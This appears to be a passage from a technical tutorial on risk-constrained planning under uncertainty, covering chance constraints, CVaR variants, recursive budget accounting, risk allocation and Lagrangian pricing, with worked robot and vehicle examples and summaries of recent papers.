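All the forms so far average over what the robot might observe. Suppose it has a microphone that picks up footsteps on 2 percent of crossings, and that driving on then has a risk of 0.04. On the other 98 percent, the risk is 0.0002. Always driving on has an overall risk of 0.02 × 0.04 + 0.98 × 0.0002, which is just under 0.001. This policy satisfies the chance constraint, even though the risk of driving on after hearing footsteps is 40 times the permitted average.

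A limit at every belief excludes this:

r(b, a) ≤ δ for every belief b that the policy may reach and every action a that it may take there

The designer chooses the risk measure r. It can be the risk of the next action alone or the execution risk, which is the probability that following the policy from the current belief onward leads to a failure. If r covers only the next action, the total risk of failure can still grow with the number of steps.

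Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, argue that a limit on an averaged total ensures safety only in limited cases, because the sum can hide large individual values. They also object to enforcing a limit only at the start of the search, because such a planner evaluates an action by assuming future behaviour that its own later planning sessions may rule out. Their planner removes unsafe actions throughout the search tree. It checks the belief after each observation and also after each action, when the robot has committed to the action but has not yet received the observation.

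At the blind crossing, a belief-wise limit of 0.001 on execution risk rules out the random policy that drives straight through one time in nine. Driving at the initial belief has a risk of 0.005, which exceeds the limit however rarely the robot does it. Looking first remains admissible because its risk is 0.0005 at the start and 0.000505 after the robot sees nobody. This kind of limit suits an operator who would have to defend each decision on the evidence the robot had at the time. But some beliefs may have no admissible action. If a person steps out when the robot is halfway across, stopping, reversing and driving on may all have a risk above 0.001, and the designer needs a separate rule for that case.

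### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst given fraction of outcomes. Let the fraction be α = 0.05. In the alley, the worst 5 percent of runs consist of 0.5 percent with a collision and 4.5 percent with no cost, so their average is 0.1. Along the hedge, all of the worst 5 percent have a scrape, so their average is 0.01. CVaR therefore differs tenfold between two routes with the same mean. The general definition for a random cost X is:

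CVaR(X) = min over w of { w + E[ max(X − w, 0) ] ÷ α }

The number w is a threshold, and the second term is the expected excess above it, divided by α. In the alley the best threshold is 0, which gives 0.005 ÷ 0.05 = 0.1. Along the hedge the best threshold is 0.01, and no run exceeds it, so the second term is 0.

With α = 1, CVaR is the mean cost, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible cost. A limit of c on CVaR guarantees that no more than a fraction α of runs cost more than c. For a single failure with cost 1 and probability p no greater than α, CVaR is p ÷ α. A limit of 0.02 on the average cost of the worst 5 percent of runs is therefore equivalent to a chance constraint of 0.001. CVaR becomes useful when failures differ in severity or when harm builds up over a run.

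### Three places to apply CVaR

In a POMDP the designer also has to decide which quantity should have its tail measured. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, set out three versions. Here c(s, a) is the cost of an action in a known state, c(b, a) is its average over the belief, and b′ is the next belief:

- CVaR of total cost: V(b₀) = CVaR[ Σₜ γᵗ c(bₜ, aₜ) ]
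- Iterated CVaR: V(b) = c(b, a) + γ CVaR[ V(b′) ]
- CVaR of immediate cost: V(b) = CVaR[ c(s, a) ] + γ E[ V(b′) ]

The total-cost version ranks whole runs, which matches what most people mean by "the worst 5 percent of runs", but the planner has to track the distribution of totals, and this makes exact step-by-step calculation intractable. Iterated CVaR uses the worst fraction of next beliefs, then the worst fraction of what follows each of those, and so on. The immediate-cost version uses the worst fraction of states the robot might be in now and takes an ordinary average over the future.

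Two small examples, the blind crossing and a road with two gates, show how much these choices can differ. Each gate is shut with probability 0.1, and passing a shut gate costs 1. The robot learns whether a gate is shut when it arrives there. All CVaR figures use α = 0.05 and no discount.

| Measure | Crossing, drive straight through | Crossing, look first | Two gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.2 |
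| CVaR of the cost actually incurred | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.2 |
| CVaR of total belief-averaged cost | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 1.2 |
| Iterated CVaR | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 2 |
| CVaR of immediate cost | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

At the crossing, the total-cost and iterated versions show almost no tail because both average each step's cost over the belief before ranking outcomes. A robot that drives without looking receives no observation, so every run has the same belief-averaged cost of 0.005. The immediate-cost version captures the danger because whether a person is behind the wall is part of the robot's uncertainty about the present state.

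The pattern reverses at the gates. The robot knows whether each gate is shut when it incurs the cost, so the immediate-cost version reduces to the plain average of 0.2. Iterated CVaR is 2, as if both gates were always shut, although both are shut in only one run in a hundred. A designer who wants to limit the tail of actual harm should therefore check whether a planner averages over the belief before applying the risk measure.

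A very small α can also remove the robot's reason to look first. With α = 0.001, the immediate-cost figure is 0.5 for driving straight through and 0.496 for looking first. After the robot has looked and seen nobody, the probability that a person is there is still 0.00101, so the worst thousandth of the belief still consists entirely of states with a person in them.

### Small tails need many samples

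A planner usually estimates these quantities from simulated runs, and only a fraction α of the runs falls in the tail. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 determine the CVaR for α = 0.05 and 10 for α = 0.01.

*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) restates a 2007 result by David Brown that bounds the error in a CVaR estimate. Suppose the cost lies between 0 and 1 and has a continuous distribution. With n sampled runs and probability at least 1 − ε, the true CVaR exceeds the estimate by at most √(5 ln(3/ε) ÷ (αn)). With the same probability, it falls below the estimate by at most (1/α) √(ln(1/ε) ÷ (2n)).

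For a margin of 0.1 and ε = 0.05, about 150 runs are enough to estimate a mean. Guarding against an underestimate of CVaR takes about 41,000 runs at α = 0.05 and 205,000 at α = 0.01. Guarding against an overestimate takes about 60,000 and 1.5 million runs at the same values of α. These bounds are conservative, and sharper ones exist, but smaller tails clearly need more runs. Under these bounds, halving the tail fraction α doubles the number of runs needed to guard against underestimates and quadruples the number needed to guard against overestimates.

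### Planners that minimise CVaR

Pariente and Indelman published papers on all three versions in 2026. The papers minimise or estimate CVaR but don't impose a budget, so an operator would still have to compare the result with a limit.

*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, January 2026) adapts two tree-search planners, POMCPOW and PFT-DPW, to iterated CVaR. It tests them on LaserTag, in which a robot must find and tag an opponent using noisy range sensors, and on a version of LightDark. With α = 0.1 and 200 episodes per setting, the adapted planners lowered iterated CVaR by between 17 percent (POMCPOW on LaserTag) and 51 percent (PFT-DPW on LightDark). The scores are rough because the evaluation sampled only five next beliefs at each of three steps. At α = 0.1, the CVaR estimate from five samples is just the largest of the five.

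The same paper proves error bounds for two simpler algorithms, one that evaluates a fixed policy and one that tries every action on sampled futures. The bounds shrink as the number of sampled beliefs grows, but the error is multiplied by roughly 1/α at every step. For the ten-step horizon used in the experiments, the bound contains the factor Σₖ (10 − k) ÷ αᵏ, with k running from 0 to 9. This factor is 55 when α = 1 and about 1.2 billion when α = 0.1, which is too large for the guarantee to have practical value.

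The February paper is about speed. Evaluating the CVaR of total cost takes many simulated runs, and a realistic sensor model makes each one slow. Pariente and Indelman simulate with a simpler sensor model and calculate limits on the CVaR under the realistic one. Let d be the largest difference between the two models' cumulative probabilities for the total cost. If d is less than α, then:

CVaR of the true total at α ≤ (d/α) × maximum cost + (1 − d/α) × CVaR of the simplified total at α − d

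In effect, the formula assigns the maximum possible cost to a share d/α of the tail. If the upper limit is below the operator's budget, the policy complies. Once d reaches α, the formula gives only the maximum cost, so bounding a small tail requires a very accurate simplified model.

On fixed action sequences, the method was 20.89 times as fast as the full calculation on LightDark, 8.87 times on LaserTag and 7.62 times on Push, in which a robot pushes an object to a target. With a trained neural-network policy on LightDark, it was about five times as fast. In every task the limits correctly separated a safe route from a dangerous one. However, the main comparison used α = 0.5, which covers the worst half of all runs, and the estimated d ranged from 0.20 to 0.53. On LaserTag d exceeded α, so the limits were based on the largest and smallest sampled totals. In that case, the paper's theorem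 guarantees each limit with a probability of only about 0.45. The method therefore gives good evidence for ranking routes, but much weaker evidence that a route meets a budget on rare harm.

The September paper introduces the immediate-cost version, which is practical because an existing planner needs only a new cost calculation. Pariente and Indelman applied it to POMCPOW and PFT-DPW on four tasks, with α = 0.1, 200 particles and 500 episodes per setting. In their LaserTag, each step in a danger zone earns 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 90 with probability 0.1. These average to zero, so danger zones don't lower the expected reward, and ordinary POMCPOW spent 4.03 steps per episode in them. The immediate-cost version spent only 0.04 and reduced the summed CVaR cost from 188.0 to 5.4. The iterated version did almost as well, with 0.02 steps and a cost of 8.1.

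This caution made the planners less successful in Push, where a robot has to push an object past an obstacle. The immediate-cost planners reduced collisions by roughly 40 percent, to between 1.66 and 1.78 per episode, but they reached the goal in only 27 to 33 percent of episodes, compared with 59 to 71 percent for the other planners. POMCPOW with iterated CVaR offered a better compromise, with 2.18 collisions per episode and a 71 percent success rate, compared with 2.79 and 64 percent for ordinary POMCPOW.

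The paper acknowledges that the immediate-cost version does not directly control the tail of the total. Its appendix states that these planners still had the best CVaR of total return on all four tasks, but the accompanying table contradicts this. POMCPOW with iterated CVaR was ahead on LightDark, LaserTag and the pursuit game PacMan, but its lead was clear only on LightDark.

The theory for this version suits small tails better than the theory for iterated CVaR. The planner calculates each step's CVaR directly from its particles, so the error from sampling future beliefs doesn't depend on α. The error from replacing the true belief with particles grows as 1/α, but it isn't multiplied again at each step. The number of particles needed for the guarantee rises roughly as 1/α², and 200 particles are too few at α = 0.1.

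### A tree search with a CVaR budget

*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) presents a planner that maximises expected reward while keeping the CVaR of total cost within a budget. The planner assumes that the agent sees the state, so the guarantees do not cover errors in a belief. A second version adds a safety margin to each CVaR estimate, and this margin shrinks as the search visits a state more often. The paper uses α the other way round, so its "CVaR at 0.9" refers to the worst 10 percent.

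The guarantee holds once the search has visited every internal node often enough, and the required number of visits grows as the inverse square of the tail fraction. With one cost, a margin of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives about 148,000 visits per node for the worst 10 percent and 14.8 million for the worst 1 percent. A planner that must choose an action within seconds could rarely visit every node that often in a sizeable tree.

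In a simulated highway task with 30 runs per method, CVaR at 0.9 was 0.695 for plain tree search, 0.298 for the basic version and 0.236 for the version with the margin. Average reward rose from 0.414 for plain search to 0.763 and 0.836. It is less clear whether the planners kept to the budget of 0.2 per step, or 4 over the 20-step horizon. All three methods, including plain search, kept to it if the reported CVaR figures are totals, but none did if they are averages per step.

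### A limit on every run

The strictest form allows no exceptions:

Pr( Σₜ C(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ c ) = 1

Requiring that a failure never happen is equivalent to a chance constraint with a permitted risk of zero (Δ = 0). Chatterjee and colleagues treat this as a special case of their problem.

If the robot at the blind crossing must never hit anyone, it can almost never cross. Each look misses one person in ten, so a robot that sees nobody still has a 0.000505 risk of hitting someone if it drives on. More looks would reduce that risk, but never to zero. In this simple model, the robot could cross only after it had seen somebody and watched them leave, which would happen on 0.9 percent of its visits.

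The rule works where there is a hard limit on how much of the budget each action can use. If the robot uses at most 2 percent of its battery on any street, a route of 40 streets can't use more than 80 percent. Checking this requires a list of what can happen but not how likely each outcome is, so wrong probabilities don't affect the guarantee. The guarantee does fail if the list leaves out something the robot can meet, such as a headwind.

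### Matching the form to the requirement

A designer can impose several limits at once, such as a chance constraint on the whole delivery and a looser limit at every belief. The limit at every belief would stop the robot from driving on after hearing footsteps.

| Requirement | Form | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the average repair bill per delivery below a set sum | Expected total cost, undiscounted | A few very expensive runs |
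| Touch a person in at most one delivery in 1,000 | Chance constraint over the whole run | High risk after a rare warning sign; severe as well as mild contact |
| Use more than 80 percent of the battery in at most one run in 1,000 | Chance constraint on total cost | A completely flat battery in that one run |
| Keep a steady hazard low throughout a long patrol | Limit at each step | A total that grows with the length of the patrol |
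| Allow a fixed risk per task plus a little for each step | Interval risk bound | Use of the fixed part all at once |
| Never act when the evidence shows a risk above 0.001 | Limit at every belief | A large total over many small risks, if the limit covers only the next action |
| Keep the average damage in the worst 5 percent of runs below a set sum | CVaR of total cost, without averaging over the belief first | Extreme damage in a much smaller share of runs |
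| Plan for bad news at every stage | Iterated CVaR | Danger that no observation reveals |
| Avoid actions that would do great harm in an unlikely present state | CVaR of immediate cost | Runs in which known costs pile up |
| Never run out of battery | Limit on every run | Anything that stays within the limit, however wasteful |

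## Keeping account of the budget as the mission unfolds

A budget on expected total cost applies to the whole plan, as evaluated from the starting belief. Once the mission begins, the robot makes observations, takes risks and often plans again. The original budget doesn't determine how much more cost the robot may incur, so the planner needs a rule for that, and a poor rule can multiply the total risk several times.

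### A rover that enters a tunnel it believes is rocky

Ho and colleagues illustrate the problem with a rover in a cave. Driving over rocks damages its wheels, at a cost of 10, and the budget for expected total cost is 5. The rover can take a detour, which earns a reward of 10 and always costs 5, or drive up to tunnel A, where it earns 12 if it goes through.

Tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5. A sensor at its mouth reports "rocky" or "not rocky" and is right 80 percent of the time, so the two reports are equally likely. After a "rocky" report, the probability of rocks is 0.8 and the expected cost of going through is 8. After a "not rocky" report, the expected cost is 2.

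Driving through the tunnel regardless of the sensor's report has an expected cost of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, which is exactly the budget. The detour has the same expected cost and earns 2 less reward, so the solution to a constrained POMDP is to take the tunnel. In half of all runs, the sensor reports "rocky" and the rover drives in anyway, at an expected cost of 8, even though another tunnel with a lower reward has an expected cost within the budget.

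Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". By design, the plan exceeds the budget after some observations, because safer outcomes after others bring the average back down. The robot in the previous section that drives on after hearing footsteps does the same. A better solver would not help, because this is the best plan for the problem as stated. Banning random choices would not help either, since the rover's plan is already deterministic.

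Learned planners can show a similar pattern. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) trained several planners in a wargame simulator on five air-strike scenarios. A mission counted as a violation if it broke a limit, such as one on the survival of crewed aircraft, and the permitted violation rate was 5 percent. One planner that constrained only the average met its budget but broke the limits at almost four times the permitted rate in one scenario.

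### Why replanning changes the plan

Most planning algorithms rely on Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from any point the robot reaches. This lets a planner work backwards through the belief tree and solve each branch separately.

The principle fails for the rover. Suppose it plans again after the report "rocky", with its budget of 5 still intact. Tunnel A now has an expected cost of 8, so the new plan takes the other tunnel. To reproduce the original decision, the planner would have to take into account that the rover would have gone through at a cost of only 2 after the report "not rocky". That saving allows a cost of 8 on this branch, but it comes from a branch that the report has already ruled out.

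Replanning can also make the earlier decision a poor one. The rover drives up to tunnel A because it expects to go through, but then turns away about half the time. When Ho and colleagues made an ordinary constrained solver replan at every step of this example, its average reward fell from 12.00 to 6.12, which is less than the 10 it would have earned by taking the detour at the start.

### A remaining budget at every step

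The remedy that Ho and colleagues propose is the recursively constrained POMDP. It keeps the original budget but also requires the plan to stay within a remaining budget at every belief it can reach. At the start, the remaining budget d₀ equals ĉ. After each action it becomes:

dₜ₊₁ = (dₜ − C(bₜ, aₜ)) ÷ γ

At every step, the expected cost of following the plan from there onward must be no more than dₜ.

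Dividing by γ corrects for discounting. In the original budget, a cost one step later counts at only γ times its value, so the unspent part can cover a slightly larger cost at that step. With a budget of 5, γ = 0.95 and a first action with an expected cost of 1, the remaining budget is (5 − 1) ÷ 0.95, or about 4.21.

The robot deducts C(bₜ, aₜ), the expected cost at the belief it held when it acted, and later evidence doesn't change that amount. With no discounting, a rover that enters tunnel A after "not rocky" deducts 2 and has 3 left. If it then hits rocks, its remaining budget is still 3, although its wheels have taken 10 units of damage. This accounting makes sense for a robot that cannot measure its own costs.

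When the robot can observe the cost, a planner can deduct the actual amount from the budget. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), Sauté RL, a method by Sootla and colleagues, adds the remaining safety budget to the state and aims to stay within it with probability 1. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also adds the budget to the state, for agents that learn from recorded data, and divides by γ in the same way.

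Tracking the budget sometimes requires adding more than a single number to the state. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) gives a scheme for limiting the probability of failure over a whole mission, but the scheme has to add an entire function to the state. The paper presents the scheme mainly as a foundation for approximate methods.

In the cave, the remaining budget after "rocky" is still 5, so the rover may not enter tunnel A at an expected cost of 8, and the best admissible plan is the detour. At the blind crossing, the recursive rule excludes the policy that drives straight through one time in nine, because driving through deducts 0.005 from a budget of 0.001 and leaves −0.004. The only admissible policy is to look every time.

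A fixed limit at every belief would give the same result at a single crossing, but over a longer mission the remaining budget shrinks as the robot uses it.

### Why the robot no longer needs to randomise

A recursively constrained POMDP has a deterministic optimal policy if at least one policy is admissible. Suppose an optimal policy chooses at random between two actions at some point. Each action leads to its own set of later histories, and the policy has to stay within the remaining budget in every one of them. Each action must therefore be admissible on its own, because staying under budget after one cannot offset exceeding it after the other. The planner can keep whichever action has the higher expected reward and drop the other without losing reward. Repeating this wherever the policy randomises leaves a deterministic policy that is at least as good.

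In an ordinary constrained POMDP, the result of a coin toss works like the sensor report in the cave. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2016) makes this point with the example of choosing a landing site on Mars. In its simulation, which uses the real terrain of East Margaritifer, the best deterministic policy took much less risk than the limit allowed. A randomized policy could use the remaining risk. But the paper concedes that the chosen action may violate the limit for somebody who knows the result of the toss before the landing.

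The recursive rule still limits expected cost, so the rover may enter tunnel A after a "not rocky" report if its remaining budget is at least 2, even though it will incur a cost of 10 in one out of five such cases. Ho and colleagues see their rule as a compromise between averaging over all observations and forbidding any overspending. They consider a ban on overspending too conservative when the state is hidden. They also suggest that some applications may need a recursive limit on failure probability or another measure of risk instead.

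### How ARCS finds an admissible plan

Ho and colleagues solve these problems with ARCS (Admissibility Recursively Constrained Search), an algorithm that builds a tree of beliefs before the mission starts. Each node stores a belief, its remaining budget, and upper and lower bounds on future reward and cost. It also stores the number of steps for which ARCS can guarantee that the current plan stays within budget.

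1. **Prepare a cautious policy.** ARCS uses a standard POMDP solver to find a policy that keeps expected cost close to the minimum. The robot follows this policy wherever the tree ends.
2. **Sample.** ARCS walks down from the root and adds new nodes. About half the time it chooses actions and observations at random. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest possible reward and the observation that contributes most to the uncertainty at the root.
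3. **Back up.** At each sampled node, ARCS recalculates the bounds from the nodes below. It then picks the action with the highest guaranteed reward among those whose worst estimated cost fits the remaining budget. If none fits, it takes the action with the lowest cost and marks the node as having no guarantee.
4. **Prune.** ARCS removes a node if even its lowest possible cost exceeds the remaining budget. It also removes actions that lead to such nodes, and actions that cannot earn as much as an alternative already known to be admissible.
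5. **Stop.** ARCS repeats steps 2 to 4 until it can guarantee the plan for an unlimited number of steps and the reward is within a chosen margin of the optimum.

The hardest step is the last one, accounting for costs beyond the end of a branch. There, ARCS usually assumes that the cautious policy will incur its highest one-step cost at every future step. If that cost is 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the discounted total is 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 2, so a remaining budget of 2 or more is certainly enough. With a remaining budget of 1, ARCS can guarantee staying within budget for only 13 steps. The true cost may be far lower, but ARCS has to search deeper to establish that.

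ARCS may therefore never stop, even if an admissible plan exists. If it stops, its plan is admissible and close to optimal. A designer can set a time limit and accept the best plan found so far, with its guaranteed number of steps. The published version handles only one type of cost.

ARCS also scales less well than ordinary solvers, because it cannot share results as easily between nodes that have the same belief but different remaining budgets. Ho and colleagues tested this by raising the budget to 1,000, high enough to make the budget irrelevant. On a version of RockSample, in which a rover looks for valuable rocks, ARCS reached a reward of 15.3 after 1,000 seconds, while SARSOP, an unconstrained solver, reached 24.0.

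### How often ordinary plans overspend

Ho and colleagues compared ARCS with CGCP, a solver for ordinary constrained POMDPs, and with a version of CGCP that replans at every step from the current belief and remaining budget. They simulated most policies 1,000 times but ran the replanning version only 100 times because it was slow.

In the reported results, a "violation" means that the remaining budget became negative at some point in the run. CGCP can have violations and still meet the constraint it was designed for, which applies only to the average from the start. In Tunnels, for example, its violation rate was 0.50, but its average cost was 1.01 against a budget of 1, which is on target within sampling error. The violation rate measures how often a plan relies on averaging across observations. ARCS had a rate of zero on every task, as its guarantee requires.

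| Task | Budget | CGCP: violation rate | CGCP: reward | Replanning CGCP: violation rate | Replanning CGCP: reward | ARCS: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave example | 5 | 0.51 | 12.00 | 0.00 | 6.12 | 10.00 |
| Tunnels | 1 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.31 | 1.22 | 1.03 |
| RockSample, 4 rocks | 1 | 0.51 | 10.43 | 0.78 | 1.68 | 6.52 |
| RockSample, 7 rocks | 1 | 0.41 | 11.98 | 0.18 | 9.64 | 11.77 |
| RockSample, 8 rocks | 1 | 0.36 | 10.78 | 0.20 | 11.17 | 6.61 |

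Tunnels is a larger version of the cave example. Three tunnels offer rewards of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5, and they contain rocks with probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0. CGCP entered the most rewarding tunnel about half the time, even after observing that it was rocky. ARCS never entered it and chose between the other two based on its observations. This reduced the reward by 36 percent and the average cost by more than half, from 1.01 to 0.44.

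The stricter rule lowered ARCS's reward by only about 2 percent with seven rocks, but by almost 40 percent with eight. Part of the larger loss may come from ARCS's weaker search, since every solver had a limit of 300 seconds. Replanning with the ordinary formulation was an unreliable substitute for the stricter rule. It usually reduced violations, but on the smallest RockSample task it raised the violation rate from 0.51 to 0.78 and lost most of the reward.

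### When averaging is reasonable

Some costs can balance out between runs. Suppose a fleet of robots shares an electricity budget. One run that uses 8 units and another that uses 2 consume as much in total as two runs that use 5 each. Forbidding the first robot from using 8 units gives up reward without saving any electricity. Ho and colleagues mention a rover's energy budget as an application of constrained POMDPs. But if each robot has only its own battery, another robot's savings cannot help it, and the designer needs a limit on every run.

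The cave example also shows that, under the recursive rule, a rover can earn less when it has better information. The tunnel plan sends the rover through the tunnel whatever the sensor reports, so it incurs a cost of 10 in half of all runs with or without a sensor. Without a sensor, the belief stays at 0.5 and the expected cost is 5, so the rule allows the rover to go through and earn 12. With the sensor, the rule forbids the same plan, and the rover takes the detour and earns 10. Both plans have an average cost of 5, but the detour incurs 5 every time, while the tunnel incurs either 10 or nothing.

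Bagci and colleagues give an example of a similar trade-off with two equally likely situations, A and B. A cautious plan earns a reward of 0.8 in either situation. It never breaks a limit in A, but it breaks one in 10 percent of missions in B. Standing down earns 0.3 and never breaks a limit. If violations are capped at 5 percent on average across the two situations, the planner can use the cautious plan in both, for an average reward of 0.8. If the 5 percent cap applies to each situation separately, the planner must stand down in B, which lowers the average reward to 0.55.

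For injuries, averaging limits the total number of people hurt, and a rule that ignores this total may give up a lot of useful work without reducing injuries. But averaging would also sometimes let the robot go ahead despite clear evidence of danger and a safer option, and few operators would want to justify a resulting injury to the victim by citing the robot's caution on other days.

### Ten crossings on one budget

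A planner can also account for a budget incorrectly because it plans only part of the mission at a time. Suppose the delivery robot has ten blind crossings on its route and a budget of 0.01 for the whole mission. At each crossing, driving straight through adds a collision chance of 0.005, while looking first adds 0.0005 and takes 5 seconds. The planner adds up these chances, which slightly overestimates the probability of at least one collision.

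A planner might consider only the next crossing and reset the budget to 0.01 each time. Driving straight through has a 0.005 chance of collision, which is always within that budget, so the planner does this at all ten crossings. The collision chances add up to 0.05, and if the crossings are independent, the probability of at least one collision is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 0.049. This is almost five times the limit, although each decision appeared to use only half the budget.

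If the planner deducts each risk from the budget but still doesn't look ahead to later crossings, the robot drives straight through the first two and uses up the whole budget. At the third crossing, even looking first is too risky, so the robot has no admissible action and needs a fallback.

A planner that considers the whole mission can calculate how many direct crossings the budget allows. With n direct crossings out of ten, the total risk is 0.005n + 0.0005(10 − n), which stays within the budget of 0.01 only if n is at most 1.11. The robot can therefore drive straight through one crossing and look first at the other nine, for a total risk of 0.0095.

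| Rule | Direct crossings | Looks | Sum of collision chances | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the full budget each time | 10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 s |
| Deduct, but don't look ahead | 2 | 0 | 0.01 | Stuck at the third crossing |
| Allow exactly 0.001 at each crossing | 0 | 10 | 0.005 | 50 s |
| Plan the whole mission | 1 | 9 | 0.0095 | 45 s |

A planner that sees one crossing at a time can reach the same total if it knows how many crossings are left. It sets aside 0.0005 for each later crossing and uses only the rest. At the first crossing it sets aside 0.0045, which leaves 0.0055, so it can drive straight through. After that it never has more than 0.001 available, so it always looks before crossing.

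The robot could also recalculate its allowance at every step. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a limit on each action that depends on the remaining budget, the remaining time and the context. In the simplest version, the robot could divide its remaining budget equally among the remaining crossings. It would then look before each of the first nine crossings, because its share there is always below 0.005. At the last crossing, it would have 0.0055 left and could drive straight through.

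### The same error in a moving vehicle

Huang and colleagues show that restoring the budget can make a planner exceed its risk limit even when it plans several steps ahead. In their example, a racing car approaches two sharp curves and must keep its total chance of crashing to 0.1. Taking a curve fast carries a 0.1 chance of a crash, and taking it slowly carries none. The initial plan is to take the first curve fast and the second slowly. If the car survives the first curve, the planner restores the budget to 0.1 and plans to take the second fast too. The total chance of a crash is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

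The error can grow with the length of the planning window. Suppose a planner looks N steps ahead and each plan has a budget of N steps' worth of risk. The planner may spend the whole budget on the first step, carry out that step, and then replan with a full budget. In the worst case, this happens at every step, and the mission takes N times the risk the designer intended.

Their own planner deducts the risk of each action from a running budget. It also deducts the risk of an emergency stop afterwards, so the vehicle can still stop if the planner finds no admissible plan at the next step. If the operator allows a certain amount of risk per unit of time, the planner adds that amount back at every step.

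They tested it in a simulated truck yard, where another vehicle turned left at a junction and the collision limit was 0.01 per run. Over 1,000 runs, their planner had a collision rate of 0.010. A planner that assumed the most likely future observations and did not keep a running budget had a rate of 0.015. With standard errors of 0.003 and 0.004, this difference is too small to show that the second planner exceeds the limit. Another planner that restored its budget had a rate of only 0.001. It was very cautious because it predicted other vehicles' movements as if it would receive no further observations, and each run had only one risky event on which it could overspend.

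A second test used a budget of one in a million and a more complicated junction with two other vehicles. No planner had a collision in 1,000 runs, but that is far too few runs to show whether they met a limit that low. The running budget did reduce the navigation cost by 9.6 percent compared with the cautious planner.

Huang and colleagues also ran their planner on a real truck among simulated vehicles. The planner started with a budget of 0.00001 and gained 0.000001 at each step. It used most of its budget when a simulated truck turned across the real truck's path. The planner replanned 20 times a second. If it gained 0.000001 each time, the budget would grow by 0.072 per hour, so a designer has to check how long a step is before accepting a per-step allowance.

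### Dividing the risk over a journey

Deciding in advance where a mission should take its risks is called risk allocation. If δᵢ is the risk allowed at step i and Δ is the limit for the mission, the planner chooses the shares so that:

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ ≤ Δ

By Boole's inequality, this keeps the total probability of failure within Δ. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) explains the idea with a racing car that must keep its chance of hitting a wall below 0.1 percent. Driving closer to the wall shortens the route at a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver leaves a wide margin on the straights and a narrow one at the corner.

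If errors in the vehicle's position follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a share δ corresponds to a margin of σ Φ⁻¹(1 − δ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. On a journey of ten steps with σ = 10 cm at each, splitting a budget of 0.001 equally gives each step 0.0001 and a margin of 37 cm. If the nine steps on the straight get only 0.00001 each, the corner can have 0.00091, which reduces its margin to 31 cm and increases the others to 43 cm. The margins differ much less than the shares because the tail of a normal distribution falls off so quickly.

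Adding up the risks counts a run with two failures twice, which makes the plan too cautious. The effect is small when failures are independent, because a plan that uses its full limit of 1 percent still has a true risk of at least 0.995 percent. But if ten constraints all fail in exactly the same runs, the true risk of such a plan is only a tenth of the limit.

An equal split usually wastes far more than this. In an example in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), a vehicle has to stay inside a region with several boundaries. With equal shares, its true risk was much lower than the amount allocated. The paper then repeatedly adjusted the shares and solved the problem again, using a method that never increases the cost. This gave more risk to the two boundaries the vehicle stayed close to, and the true risk came close to the allocation throughout the journey.

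More recent methods choose the shares and the vehicle's movements together. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (Barbosa and Löfberg, 2026) also lets the planner choose how strongly the vehicle will correct for disturbances, from 125 precomputed settings. The simulated vehicle had to reach a target area without leaving a permitted region and, in one version, while avoiding an obstacle. The planner planned ten steps ahead and could allocate a total risk of 0.15.

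With the obstacle, solving a separate problem for every setting took an average of 224 seconds per decision, while Barbosa and Löfberg's fastest formulation took 0.35 seconds. This makes repeated planning much more practical, but the limit of 0.15 applies to each ten-step plan, so a longer journey would still need a running budget. They also note that they did not address recursive feasibility, the guarantee that a vehicle with an admissible plan now will still have one at the next step.

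## Planners that put an adjustable price on cost

A budget rule determines how much cost a plan may incur, but the planner still has to find a good plan within that limit. Most POMDP solvers maximise a single reward and cannot handle cost as a separate quantity. A planner can work around this by multiplying cost by a price, subtracting the result from the reward, and adjusting the price until the plan's cost matches the budget. The fixed penalty discussed earlier works the same way, except that the designer has to choose it.

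### From a budget to a price

For a policy π, let V_R(π) be the expected total reward from the starting belief and V_C(π) the expected total cost. The Lagrangian combines them with a price λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = V_R(π) − λ [ V_C(π) − ĉ ]

At the blind crossing, λ is the number of seconds of delay that count as much as one collision in the planner's objective. For a fixed λ, the term λĉ is the same for every policy, so any standard POMDP solver can find the policy with the highest L by using the reward R(s, a) − λC(s, a).

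Let D(λ) be that highest value. A policy within the budget has V_C(π) − ĉ ≤ 0, so its L is at least as large as its reward. So at every price λ, D(λ) is at least the best reward available within the budget. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) shows that the lowest value of D equals that best reward if the policy may randomise.

At the crossing, driving straight through has L = −0.004λ and looking first has L = −5 + 0.0005λ. D(λ) is the larger of the two. As λ increases, the first falls and the second rises, so D reaches its minimum of −4.44 where they meet, at λ = 1,111. This matches the average delay of 4.44 seconds for the policy that drives straight through one time in nine.

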